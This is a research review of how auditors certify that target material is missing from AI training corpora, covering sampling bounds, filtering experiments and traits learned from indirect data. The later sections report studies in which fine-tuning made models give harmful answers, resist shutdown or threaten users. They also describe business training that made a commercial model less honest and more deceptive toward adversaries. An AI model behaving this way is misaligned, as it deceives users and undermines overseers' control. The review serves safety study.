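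The person who reads the sample should not know which group each document came from. A reader who knows the audit has passed every document in a group may expect to find nothing there. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, argue that recall estimates are meaningful only if the judgements behind them are independent of the process being tested. They build blind assessment into the review.

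### When to stop searching

An auditor who finds a target document in the sample will improve the filter and test it again. Lewis and colleagues describe a common version of this in legal review, in which the search continues until a sample comes back clean. Repeated testing makes it more likely that a sample will be clean by chance. Suppose each sample has a 5% chance of being clean even though too many targets remain, and the changes to the filter make no difference. After ten tests, the chance of at least one clean sample is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

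The simplest remedy is to finish the filter and then draw one new sample. An auditor who wants up to ten tests can instead allow each test a 0.5% chance of error, which raises the limit from 3/n to 5.3/n.

Systematic reviews, which try to gather all the research on a question, have a similar problem. Lewis and colleagues criticise a stopping rule that Shemilt and colleagues discussed for such reviews. Under this rule, reviewers estimate the total number of relevant papers from a random sample, then stop when they have found that many. Suppose a sample of 1,000 from 100,000 papers contains two relevant ones. The estimate is 200, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24 to 720. If the true number is 720, reviewers who stop at 200 have found only 28% of the relevant papers. If it is 100, they will read all 100,000 papers without reaching 200.

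Lewis and colleagues' own rule uses a random set of known targets and fixes in advance how many the search must find. The rule also works for setting a classifier's threshold. An auditor with 50 known targets can lower the threshold until the classifier flags 45 of them, and then be 95% confident that recall is at least 80%. Stopping at 40, or 80% of the test set, would leave the true recall below 80% more than half the time. To show 99% recall with the same confidence, the auditor would need at least 299 known targets and would have to catch every one.

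### Sampling by classifier score

If a classifier has scored every document, an auditor can sample more heavily from those that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 1 million of the 400 million passed documents are in this band, and 1% of the band are targets. A random sample of 10,000 passed documents would include only about 25 from the band, and would have a 78% chance of missing all 10,000 of the band's targets. If the auditor took 5,000 documents from the band instead, about 50 would be targets, and the auditor would know that the threshold was too high.

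The other 5,000 documents would have to cover the remaining 399 million. If all 5,000 were clean, the rule of three would still allow for about 240,000 targets among those 399 million, twice as many as a plain sample of 10,000 allows for in the entire corpus. Sampling by score is a good way to find documents that the classifier nearly caught, but it loosens the upper limit on how many the classifier failed to recognise at all.

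Adding limits together can greatly overstate how many targets an audit might have missed. Suppose auditors divide the 400 million documents into ten equal bands and read 1,000 clean documents from each. Each band could hold up to 120,000 targets, for a total of 1.2 million. That total is ten times too pessimistic, because all ten samples would have to miss that many targets by chance at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about this compounding of pessimism. With equal bands and equal samples, the auditors can pool the 10,000 documents and report a limit of 120,000.

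### Planted documents

An auditor who can't find enough real targets for a test can use planted documents to set a lower limit on recall. Catching all of 299 planted documents supports a recall of at least 99%, however rare the real targets are. Planted documents can also test a reader: if the reader spots 88 of 100 in a sample, *s* is about 0.88. The auditor has to keep a list of the planted documents and remove them before training, or the test will add target documents to the training set.

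The limit applies only to the kinds of document that were planted. Suppose those kinds make up 90% of the real targets, and the audit catches 99% of them. Its overall recall could be anywhere between 89% and 99%, depending on how many of the other 10% it catches. In practice, nobody knows what share of the real targets the planted kinds make up, so the auditor can't calculate this range.

A partial remedy is to leave out one kind of planted document, such as all those in German, while building the filter, and then test the filter on that kind. A sharp drop in recall would suggest that the filter also does badly on kinds that nobody planted.

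### Two auditors

An auditor can estimate how many related documents two independent searches both missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one auditor finds 900 target documents, another finds 800, and 720 are in both sets. The second auditor found 720 of the first auditor's 900, so the second auditor's recall is about 80%. If 800 documents are 80% of the total, the total is 1,000:

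total = (900 × 800) / 720 = 1,000

The auditors together found 900 + 800 − 720 = 980 different documents, so they missed about 20. Chance could move that figure by about ten in either direction.

This works only if a document that one auditor finds is no more or less likely to be found by the other. Suppose the corpus contains another 500 target documents that call owls "the night shift", and neither auditor knows the nickname. The three counts don't change, so the estimate is still 20 missed documents, but the auditors have actually missed 520.

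The estimate can fail even when the auditors find some documents of every kind. Suppose there are 1,000 easy targets, of which each auditor finds 90%, and 1,000 hard ones, of which each finds 10%, and that their misses are independent within each group. Each auditor then finds 1,000 documents, with 820 in common, and the formula gives a total of about 1,220. Together they have found 1,180 different documents, so they would report about 40 missed, when they actually missed 820. The estimate is too low because the easy documents account for nearly all the overlap, which makes both auditors look thorough.

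Auditors with different strengths cause the opposite error. If one reads only English and the other mostly German, they will find few of the same documents and the estimate will be too high. Overestimating is the safer error for a certificate of absence. It therefore makes sense to pair auditors that are as different as possible, such as a keyword list and a person following links between websites, as long as both search the same corpus.

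The two stages of a filtering pipeline don't qualify. If the second stage reads only what the first stage flagged, everything it finds is also in the first stage's set. The formula then gives a total equal to the number of documents the first stage found, so the estimate of missed documents is zero, however many the first stage missed.

### Could a strong model read everything?

A strong language model could judge every document in the corpus, so finding targets would not require sampling. The Redgrave study supports this idea. The AI reviewer found more relevant documents than the 24-person team and took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, compared with the team's 1,123 hours. The AI reviewer's precision was lower, at 29% against the team's 39%, but false alarms matter less when the aim is to certify absence.

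Computation is a problem mainly for small projects. By the formulas in *Deep Ignorance*, a 70-billion-parameter judge would need about two and a half times as much computation to read all 550 billion training tokens as was used to train the 6.9-billion-parameter model. If a developer's model were ten times the size of the judge, the reading would take only a few percent of the computation used for training, by the same formulas.

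A full pass removes sampling error but not the judge's own errors. At the AI reviewer's recall of 88%, the pass would miss nearly half a million of 4.1 million target documents. These misses would be systematic, so running the judge again would mostly repeat them.

To check the judge, someone who doesn't share its blind spots must therefore still read a random sample of the documents it passed. If that reader finds no targets in 10,000 documents, then by the rule of three up to 120,000 could remain in 400 million. The limit would be the same after a crude keyword search. A tighter limit requires measuring the judge's recall on targets it had no part in choosing.

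## How much missed material is enough to matter

If a sample of 10,000 documents contains no target documents, a corpus of 400 million could still contain up to 120,000 of them, or 0.03%. Whether that limit is low enough depends on how much a model can learn from such a small share of its training data. Some models have learned enough from an even smaller share that it would be misleading to call the material absent.

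### Other languages in "English" corpora

OpenAI deliberately removed non-English web pages from GPT-2's training corpus, but the model could still translate a little French. This surprised Radford, Wu and colleagues (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019), who ran a language detector over the corpus and found 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text, or 0.025%. Earlier researchers had typically used about 500 times as much French to train translation systems without paired sentences.

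GPT-2 scored 11.5 BLEU translating French into English but only 5 translating English into French, slightly worse than word-by-word substitution. The best system trained without paired sentences scored 33.5 into English. GPT-2 probably did better into English because it could already write fluent English and only had to recognise the French. A small amount of missed material has more effect when the model has already learned most of the ability from the permitted text.

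The French text was also unusually instructive, because most of the examples that Radford and colleagues printed have a French phrase right next to its English translation.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer searched six corpora used to train English models and found between about 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens in each. C4 had the most, even though Google had used a classifier to keep only English pages. RoBERTa's training data contained 222 million non-English tokens, including 40.3 million in Spanish but only 7,000 in Basque.

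Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested what RoBERTa had learned from the non-English text in its training corpus by training a simple classifier to identify parts of speech from the model's internal activity. For Spanish, the classifier was right 97.7% of the time with the smaller version of RoBERTa, compared with 90.7% for giving each word its most common label. For Basque, it was right 72.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the most common labels. The amount of text in each language predicted RoBERTa's results better than the language's similarity to English did. This is only a correlation, and they suggest retraining the models on verified English text to confirm the cause.

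### Filtering medicine token by token

Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2's French as a reason to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. For this they needed examples of medical tokens, which they got with a sparse autoencoder. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, most of which mean little on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the list as a small selection from thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable subjects. The labelling had three steps:

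1. A language model described each of about 16,000 features in an existing autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2, and another model picked out the medical ones. Discarding features with unreliable descriptions left 600.
2. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were very active on it.
3. A token next to a medical one also counted if any of the 600 features was active on it at all. Repeating this step extended the label from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter".

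Labelling the entire corpus this way would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a small classifier on a labelled portion. The classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program.

They measured the classifier with the F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

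On web text, the token classifier scored 0.894, and a similar classifier for whole documents scored 0.941. But the document classifier was a much worse filter. On medical text, an unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the computing power to match the largest document-filtered model, and 1/7,000 to match the largest token-filtered model.

The two F1 scores measure different things, which probably explains much of this. Even a perfect document classifier would leave medical passages in documents that are mostly about something else.

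The token filter also missed some of the tokens labelled as medical, about one in ten if its precision and recall were equal. The model still performed near chance on medical exams, and one answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". The missed tokens evidently weren't enough to restore the ability, perhaps because most of them were borderline cases.

### When the labels get worse

Rathi and Radford then made the filter worse on purpose by reversing some of the classifier's decisions at random. The classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. Reversing a share *r* of its decisions raises the error rate to

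0.11 + 0.78r

Reversing 5%, for example, raises the error rate to about 15%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, and each further increase did less damage. Real mistakes may have different effects because they tend to cluster. A classifier trained without examples from dentistry could miss the whole subject, whereas random errors let through a few words on every subject.

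The researchers' remedy is to lower the filter's threshold until recall is very high and accept low precision. If 1% of a corpus is medical, and a strict filter removes 99% of the medical text along with half of everything else, medical text makes up about 0.02% of what is left. A large enough model can learn its other abilities from the remaining half. In experiments with models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter filtering gave a better trade-off as the models grew, but at any given size it also made them worse at everything else.

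*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method meant to limit the damage from documents that a filter misses by confining target knowledge to designated parameters. In a test with two languages, very little information from unlabelled target text reached the other parameters. The method makes training somewhat less compute-efficient, and one artificial test is weak evidence that it would work on a corpus of web pages.

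The other is the method Glarou and Jaggi used, which trains the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. These can't include documents the classifier missed, so, as the researchers point out, the training counteracts those only if its effect spreads beyond the text it uses.

### Larger models may get more from the remnants

In these experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few samples the filter misses. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and they call for tests beyond 7 billion.

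An older experiment gives some support to the warning. Briakou and colleagues removed all training text in which their tools detected a language other than English and put English text in its place. They then tested the models on translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English without examples. The "English-only" model scored 1.1 BLEU at 1 billion parameters and 17.3 at 8 billion, compared with 12.5 and 24.0 for models trained on everything.

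The larger model could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet. It may have learned to do this from foreign text that the tools missed or from the resemblance between those languages and English, and the result fits either explanation.

This doesn't quite contradict the finding that filtering works better at scale, because Rathi and Radford measured filtered models against unfiltered ones. Their filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones, so they fell further behind. A safety certificate depends on a model's absolute ability, so a result from a small model may not hold for a large one trained on the same data.

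### How little text restores a filtered ability

Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model needed 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered one, equal to about 0.0005% of the filtered model's pretraining text. Their smallest, with about a ninth as many parameters, needed 130,000, so a larger model offered no extra protection.

But leaving 100,000 medical tokens in a pretraining corpus would almost certainly have far less effect than fine-tuning on them. Fine-tuning delivers the text all at once, at the end of training, with settings chosen to make the model learn it quickly, while missed text is scattered among billions of other tokens. No classifier is accurate enough to miss only 100,000 medical tokens, so the filtered corpus very probably contained far more. Even so, before fine-tuning, the filtered model was worse than the unfiltered one at predicting medical papers. Some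 of its catching up may also have been superficial. The unfiltered model had no extra training on medical papers, so fine-tuning could have helped the filtered model partly by teaching it how such papers are written.

Proteins allow a cleaner test because databases record which organism a protein comes from, so an auditor doesn't have to guess from the wording. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict hidden parts of protein sequences. They removed viral proteins from the training data, and in the strictest version also removed close relatives of viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins, and the effect grew as model size increased from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

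Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance. Larger models needed more fine-tuning, unlike Glarou and Jaggi's, but even the largest needed less than $80 of computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. Leaving data out of a training set is therefore weak protection if anyone can download both the model and the missing data.

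Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins restored some of its ability to rank the effects of mutations in viral ones. The average correlation between its ranking and the true one rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning and stayed ahead by 0.091, so filtering still made a difference.

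### Number, share and influence

Whether missed material matters could depend on the number of target documents, their share of the corpus, or the influence of each one. If an auditor samples 10,000 documents and finds no target material, that limits the share to 0.03%, whatever the size of the corpus. If the effect depends on share, the same sample is therefore as good for a trillion documents as for a million, but if it depends on the number, a corpus ten times as large needs a sample about ten times as large. A clean sample doesn't limit influence, because an auditor can't learn how potent the missed documents are by reading harmless ones.

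The best evidence on the number and share of missed items comes from image generators. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on different mixtures of safe and unsafe images. The unsafe images included violence, nudity and weapons. Each trained model then generated 10,000 images, 90% of them from prompts designed to elicit unsafe content.

| Training images | Unsafe training images | Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of output |
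|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5.0% | 25.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |

The same 96,000 unsafe images had a much larger effect in a corpus of 1 million than in one of 7.94 million. When unsafe images made up 9.6% of the corpus, having nearly nine times as many of them (mostly repeats) made almost no difference. The smallest corpus is an exception, perhaps because its 100,000 images were too few to train a good model.

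All these models trained for the same number of steps, so a model with a higher share of unsafe images also processed unsafe images more often. To separate the effect of the share from the effect of repeated exposure, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model for twice as long on data with 0.6% unsafe images. Doubling the training barely changed the rate of unsafe output, which went from 18.4% to 18.8%.

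Increasing unsafe images from zero to 1.2% of the training set raised the share of unsafe outputs by four percentage points, while going from 5% to 9.6% raised it by less than one. Even when most of the target material is gone, an auditor therefore can't assume that the small amount left is harmless.

For text, the evidence that share matters is weaker. RoBERTa's internal activity was more useful than that of Google's T5 for identifying parts of speech in other languages. Non-English tokens made up 0.78% of RoBERTa's data and only 0.22% of T5's, although T5's corpus contained nearly twice as many of them. But Blevins and Zettlemoyer point out that T5 also replaced many unfamiliar characters with a placeholder, which affected about 40% of Arabic tokens, so share may not be the main reason RoBERTa did better.

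Documents that an audit would count equally vary greatly in influence. Briakou and colleagues read 100 documents that their tools had identified as mixing English and French. Only 20 contained ordinary translations, while 24 had unrelated text in the two languages. At the 1.2% level, weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 points by which unsafe output rose.

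The protein models show a similar pattern. Removing all viral proteins and their relatives took out 42 times as many entries as removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans, but at 650 million parameters, the resulting loss of accuracy on viral proteins was only 1.6 times as large. The test set may partly explain this, because it sampled each group of viruses separately and so probably overrepresented human-infecting viruses relative to their numbers.

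### Facts, skills and dispositions

For facts, the number of copies probably matters most, since other text usually can't supply a missing fact. Suppose a filter misses 2% of target documents at random. A fact that appears in three documents has a 94% chance of disappearing completely (0.98³), but one that appears in 200 has less than a 2% chance (0.98²⁰⁰). The filter would therefore remove most obscure facts but leave some copies of common ones. Those copies may not be enough for the model to learn the fact, though larger models are likely to need fewer.

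A model needs many examples to learn a skill, but text on neighbouring subjects can provide some of them. GPT-2 needed little French text to translate French into English because it had already learned English. How much such text helps depends on the skill. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, their 650-million-parameter model got worse mostly at those families. Its ability to predict a family's proteins apparently came from that family's own data, much as knowledge of a fact comes from text about that fact.

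A model may need the least new information to acquire a disposition. If it can already describe people who love owls and people who don't, it needs no new facts to prefer owls. Its training only has to favour one kind of answer over another. The share of missed examples in the data therefore probably matters more than their number, because ten stories praising owls have to compete with all the stories praising other birds. The image experiments fit this idea, although producing an unsafe picture on request is partly a skill.

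Those experiments also suggest that removing every example may not remove a disposition. The model trained on no detected unsafe images still produced unsafe output 16.6% of the time. When Friedrich and colleagues discarded every training image that any of four classifiers flagged, the figure fell only to 13.6%. They suspect that the model can assemble unsafe pictures from harmless parts. All the models produced unsafe images about 1% of the time on ordinary prompts, so a test that used only those prompts would have shown no effect from any amount of unsafe training data.

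## Traits learned from data that never mentions them

A dataset can give a language model a trait even if no document in it states, describes or displays that trait.

A model can infer a fact or rule from clues in its training documents, and so learn a trait they never mention. Training on a narrow subject can also change the model's general character, although nothing in the data implies the change. Unlike subliminal learning, neither process requires a teacher model that already has the trait.

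### Naming a city from its distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, asked whether deleting a dangerous fact from training data is enough if hints about it remain. They used cities as a harmless stand-in, giving five of them, including Paris and Lagos, meaningless labels such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of each city's distance and direction from known cities. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no nearby city would reveal the location.

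No document named the hidden city, yet when the researchers asked which city a label stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. A model that had learned only which five cities were involved, and not which label belonged to which, would have been right about 20% of the time. The models could also use what they had inferred. When asked about typical food in the hidden city, they gave the right dish a probability of 57%, even when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

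An exact distance from one known city puts the hidden city somewhere on a circle. A second distance narrows it to two points, and a third usually shows which one is right. The training data had about 5,000 statements for each city, so a filter that caught 99% of them would leave about 50. That is more than enough for a person with a globe to locate the city, but it may not be enough for GPT-3.5.

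Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the statements in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them, and did not let it reason step by step. It failed to identify the cities. So if an AI auditor fails to work out a secret from documents in its prompt, that is weak evidence that a model trained on those documents won't learn the secret.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on documents that each recorded a single toss of a biased coin. One document gives little evidence of the bias, because telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time takes at least 122 tosses for 90% confidence. Yet when asked about the bias, the models gave probabilities that let the researchers correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

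The models did poorly in absolute terms when they had to identify a mixture of two mathematical functions without any label to attach the answer to. Treutlein and colleagues thought that 2024 models were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge this way, because it would take much more complicated inference. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and today's models are far more capable than either, so their conclusion probably no longer holds.

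### Deleting a construction from the corpus

Linguists have studied the same question with grammar, where a sentence that contains a construction is direct evidence for it. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) found only weak learning from indirect evidence. Studies that delete a construction from a corpus and train a new model on the rest have found more learning of this kind.

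Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" doesn't normally go with a plural. They found 2,448 of them in a corpus of 100 million words and trained models with and without them, adding other text to keep the amount of training data equal. To pass a test item, a model had to score the correct phrase higher than four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days".

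Models trained on the full training set passed 70% of the items, and models trained without the phrases passed 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25% by treating the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. A fairer baseline is 20%, because a model that scored all five versions at random would rank the correct one first that often. The 47% is well above both baselines.

In a final check by hand, the filter had caught 17 of 18 phrases. The researchers assumed that it might have missed 300 in the whole corpus. To test whether models could learn a pattern from so few examples, they planted 300 phrases in a scrambled order ("ninety whopping a pages"). The models hardly learned the scrambled pattern.

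This check is less conservative than it looks. If the 18 phrases were a random sample, catching 17 shows with 95% confidence only that recall is at least about 76%, which allows for up to about 760 missed phrases. A real phrase may also teach a model more than a scrambled one, because the rest of the corpus supports it. Stronger evidence for the result comes from models trained on the full set of scrambled phrases in place of the real ones. They saw the scrambled pattern more than two thousand times but passed only 37% of its items, a worse result than for the pattern they never saw.

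Misra and Mahowald then looked for the text from which the model had learned the deleted construction. Removing phrases that treat a plural amount as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way", made the construction 36.5% less likely. Removing random sentences had a much smaller effect. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days", which look most similar to the deleted construction, made almost no difference. This may be partly because there were fewer of them, but an auditor guessing which sentences to delete would very likely have started with those.

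Patil, Jumelet and colleagues extended the method to 15 constructions in *Filtered Corpus Training Shows that Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence* (2024). They wrote a filter for each construction, applied it to 3 million sentences from Wikipedia, and cut every corpus to the same number of sentences. They trained 160 models, half of them transformers (the design behind today's language models) and half LSTMs (an older design). They tested the models on pairs such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" and "A sketch of lights don't appear", and counted a model as right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

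Deleting a construction lowered accuracy on tests of that construction by an average of 4.6 percentage points for the transformers and 5.4 for the LSTMs. Guessing scores 50% and the filtered transformers averaged 68.8%, so filtering removed about a fifth of their advantage over guessing. Some losses were much larger than average. The transformers lost 29 points on telling "Only Bill would ever complain" from "Even Bill would ever complain", and the LSTMs lost 23 on the sketch of lights.

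Right-or-wrong scoring also hides smaller effects. For sentences like "Ann thinks that she looks like Sue", where the faulty version has "herself" instead of "she", accuracy stayed at 100% after filtering, but the gap between the two versions' log-probabilities nearly halved. A test for a trait can miss such a change if it records only which answer the model prefers.

### Finding the indirect evidence

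Patil and colleagues showed that indirect evidence must exist without identifying it. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tracked it down in the same Wikipedia corpus with influence functions, which estimate how much a model's behaviour depends on each training sentence:

change in test error if sentence *i* is removed ≈ (1/N) × qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

Here *N* is the number of training sentences. The gradient *gᵢ* describes how the error on sentence *i* changes with the model's parameters, *q* is the same for the grammar test, and *H* measures how sharply the training error curves. A sentence gets a high score if learning to predict it moves the parameters in a direction that reduces error on the grammar test. Dai and colleagues adjusted the scores so that sentences with unusually large gradients wouldn't dominate.

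For each of Patil's 15 constructions, they set aside the sentences that contained it and picked the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. They retrained the model without these, and again without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones, for every construction and all five starting models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of about 12.

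A search for related words would have missed most of this text. Sentences chosen because they shared words with the test had less effect, while the influential ones tended to share its grammatical structure. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped models choose between "themselves" and "itself" in a sentence about patients and a couch.

When Dai and colleagues ranked the whole corpus by influence, direct examples typically made up only about 6% of the top 60,000 sentences. Five constructions were common enough that they could also remove 60,000 direct examples, which did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. The comparison is uneven because they picked the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their influence, and many direct examples stayed in the corpus. They also didn't check the indirect evidence by hand, so it may include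 direct examples that the filters missed.

An auditor can't use this method to certify a dataset before training, because the scores come from a model that has already trained on it. Grammar may also be an unusually favourable case, since almost every sentence in a corpus follows the same few rules. A corpus probably contains fewer examples related to a preference for owls. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that removing every example of something from a corpus prevents a model from learning it.

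### Narrow training that changes a model's character

The data in the city and grammar experiments contained information about the answer, unlike the insecure code that Betley and colleagues used in February 2025. They fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with code that had security holes, and the models then gave toxic and harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. This is the original example of emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model made for programming.

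Betley and colleagues ran two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, so training on code wasn't enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational didn't have the effect either. The second result is a problem for auditors because it means the same kind of code can be harmful or harmless to train on, depending on the reason given for writing it. An auditor who examined only the code would reach the same verdict on both insecure-code datasets.

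Later work has reproduced the effect but made it look less clear-cut. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) induced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, then seemed to cure it almost at once with a few well-behaved examples. Much of the cure depended on the length of the responses, a feature few people would list as related to malice. After evening out the lengths while keeping the meaning the same, the researchers could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

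A certificate that a dataset doesn't cause "misalignment" is too vague to check unless it names the behaviours. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measures eight behaviours separately and compares each with the base model, using harmless training data as a control. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed, and a low overall rate could hide a large shift in one of them. Researchers who rely on a single rate can also mistake lost ability for bad character.

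In late 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on outdated names for birds began to behave as if it were the nineteenth century. An auditor searching the training data for documents about the nineteenth century, or about what year it is, would have found none.

This case combines both routes. The old names are clues to a date, since an ornithologist could probably work out roughly when people used them. But the names being old doesn't imply that it is now the nineteenth century. The model could have learned only that its user likes old bird names. Instead, it seems to have adopted the persona of someone who would use such names without thinking them old, along with that person's other beliefs.

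### How well auditors predict the effects

Until recently, researchers had only a few dozen examples of this kind, most built by hand. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) published 6,575 datasets that each change one of eight behaviours. The behaviours include resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and speaking as if from the nineteenth century. Each dataset has about 150 prompts and responses, and many read like ordinary fine-tuning data. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

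The effects are real but often modest. Ye and colleagues included a dataset if training on it made a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, show the behaviour more often by more than the margin of error. Some effects disappeared when they repeated the training on the same data. However, 72% of the datasets also had their effect on all five other models tested, the largest with 14 billion parameters.

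To find out whether people could predict the effects, Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning researchers and dropped four who failed an attention check. The remaining 21 each read eight datasets from a selection of 64 and, for each dataset, chose from the list of eight behaviours the one they thought it would cause. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did the same task.

Many datasets caused several behaviours, so Ye and colleagues counted an answer as right if it named any of them. Under that scoring, a random guess is right half the time. The table also gives results for naming the one behaviour each dataset was meant to cause. The second row is calculated from their finding that 67% of the 64 datasets made models more likely to resist shutdown.

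| Auditor | Names any behaviour the dataset causes | Names the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Always answering "resists shutdown" | About 67% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

Giving the same answer every time, without reading anything, would have scored slightly higher than the researchers did on the main measure. The AI's 86% is less impressive for the same reason. When it didn't name the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resists shutdown", which accounted for most of its remaining correct answers. But this doesn't explain its 57% on the intended behaviour, which is nearly three times the researchers' score.

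Ye and colleagues' result weakens the case for any certificate that rests on an expert looking through a dataset and finding nothing suspicious. But the experts in the study spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and usually read only the ten examples on display, so the result doesn't measure the best that experts can do. Because the researchers deliberately looked for surprising datasets, the study also doesn't show how often ordinary training data has hidden effects or how often experts would miss them.

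The task also differed from certification because every dataset had an effect, and the auditors knew it. Someone certifying real data has to decide whether there is any effect, and in most cases there may be none. An auditor that is good at choosing among eight behaviours could still wrongly flag most harmless datasets, and GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to give one answer suggests this could happen.

Auditors can miss a dataset's effect if they aren't given a list that includes it. Ye and colleagues asked an AI auditor to suggest four possible effects of each dataset in its own words. For 19% of the datasets, none of the four matched the intended behaviour.

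### The business data in Claude Opus 4.7

One example arose by accident in a commercial model. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, partly on business techniques and on dealing with adversarial agents (other parties that try to exploit it). The company later found that this training had made the model less honest, and left the training out of the next version, Opus 4.8. Ye and colleagues report that the problem was discovered only after Opus 4.7 was in use.

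Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, a report on the model's tests, describes a marked improvement in honesty when the model works as an agent. For example, it was much less likely than any earlier Claude model to keep quiet about flawed code. This fits the explanation, but Anthropic presumably changed other things between the two versions, so the improvement alone doesn't show how much of the dishonesty came from the business data.

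Removing the data may also have made the model more vulnerable to prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Opus 4.8 was somewhat easier to manipulate this way than Opus 4.7. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, strongly suspects that this is because the model no longer trained against adversaries. If so, the same examples taught both useful wariness and an unwanted habit of deception, and a filter that deletes whole documents could not have removed one and kept the other. Anthropic says its safeguards close the gap in practice.

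The effect of the business data seems more predictable than Ye and colleagues suggest when they describe the data as looking irrelevant to it. Commercial bargaining often rewards people for concealing what they would accept, and practice against opponents who cheat could easily teach a model to mislead them in return. A careful auditor who was looking for dishonesty might well have flagged the data. But an auditor would first have to think of dishonesty, out of all the habits that business training might encourage.

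### Does such data count as related?

The argument for calling the business data "related to dishonesty" is that it made the model dishonest. People want a certificate of absence so that they know what a model could have learned from its data. Hearing that no training document recommended lying doesn't help a customer who was misled by a chatbot. On this view, the only claim worth certifying is that the data has no effect on the trait.

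The objection is that this definition makes the word "related" empty. If data is related to a trait whenever it produces the trait, then no model can acquire a trait from unrelated data. Betley and colleagues' finding would be impossible by definition, yet it is interesting because insecure code seems to have nothing to do with behaviours like insulting people. The definition would also make almost any data related to almost any trait, because fine-tuning tends to shift many behaviours a little, and nobody could apply it until after training.

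One reply is to call data related to a trait if a competent auditor would predict in advance that a model trained on it would learn the trait. Stories about a cruel robot are related to cruelty because a reader would expect a model to copy the robot, but insecure code was unrelated in early 2025 because hardly anyone would have expected it to make a model cruel. An auditor can apply this definition before training, and emergent misalignment remains surprising under it.

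To make the definition exact, somebody could show an auditor many datasets of the suspect kind, mixed with matched control datasets and without labels, and calculate:

relatedness = (share of suspect datasets for which the auditor predicts the trait) − (share of control datasets for which the auditor predicts it)

If an auditor predicts resistance to shutdown for 90% of the suspect datasets and 90% of the controls, the relatedness is zero, however often the prediction comes true. If the auditor predicts it for 90% of the suspect datasets and 10% of the controls, the relatedness is 0.8. The control group is essential because without it, the constant answer in Ye's study would count as predictive skill.

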